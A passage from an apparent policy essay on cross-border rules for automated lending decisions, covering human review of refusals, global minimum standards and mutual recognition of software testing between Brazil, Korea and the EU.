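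A higher minimum standard would add a review by a person with the authority to change the result. This would help borrowers whose data are already correct, because rerunning the model would not change their result. The EU and the UK already come close to requiring such a review for decisions made by software alone. Brazil, South Korea and the US would have to change laws that their legislators wrote without this right, so countries are much less likely to agree on the higher standard.

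Any global minimum could become the most that countries require. Lenders would tell a government considering stronger rights that it was going beyond the international minimum and driving business away. The text could say that countries remain free to do more, as Basel's does, but lenders would still press them not to. Each national addition would also reduce the savings that made the minimum attractive to firms.

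Mutual recognition means that countries accept work done under each other's rules. It suits the testing of a supplier's software. If Korean examiners had tested a product that reads payslips, the Brazilian authorities could accept their security and reliability results and repeat only the tests that need Brazilian payslips. Small supervisory authorities would benefit most, provided they could tell which foreign authorities do careful work.

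Accepting foreign rules could weaken customers' rights. If a Brazilian online lender could follow Brazilian rules in Germany, Dana might ask for a review and have it done by another machine. The EU avoided a similar problem when it recognised Japan's privacy protection as equivalent to its own in January 2019, although Japan had no general rule on automated decisions. The European Commission reasoned that the company dealing with a European customer would usually make the decision in Europe and so remain under the GDPR. Financial authorities could similarly accept foreign tests of the software but let the borrower's own country decide who must reconsider a refusal.
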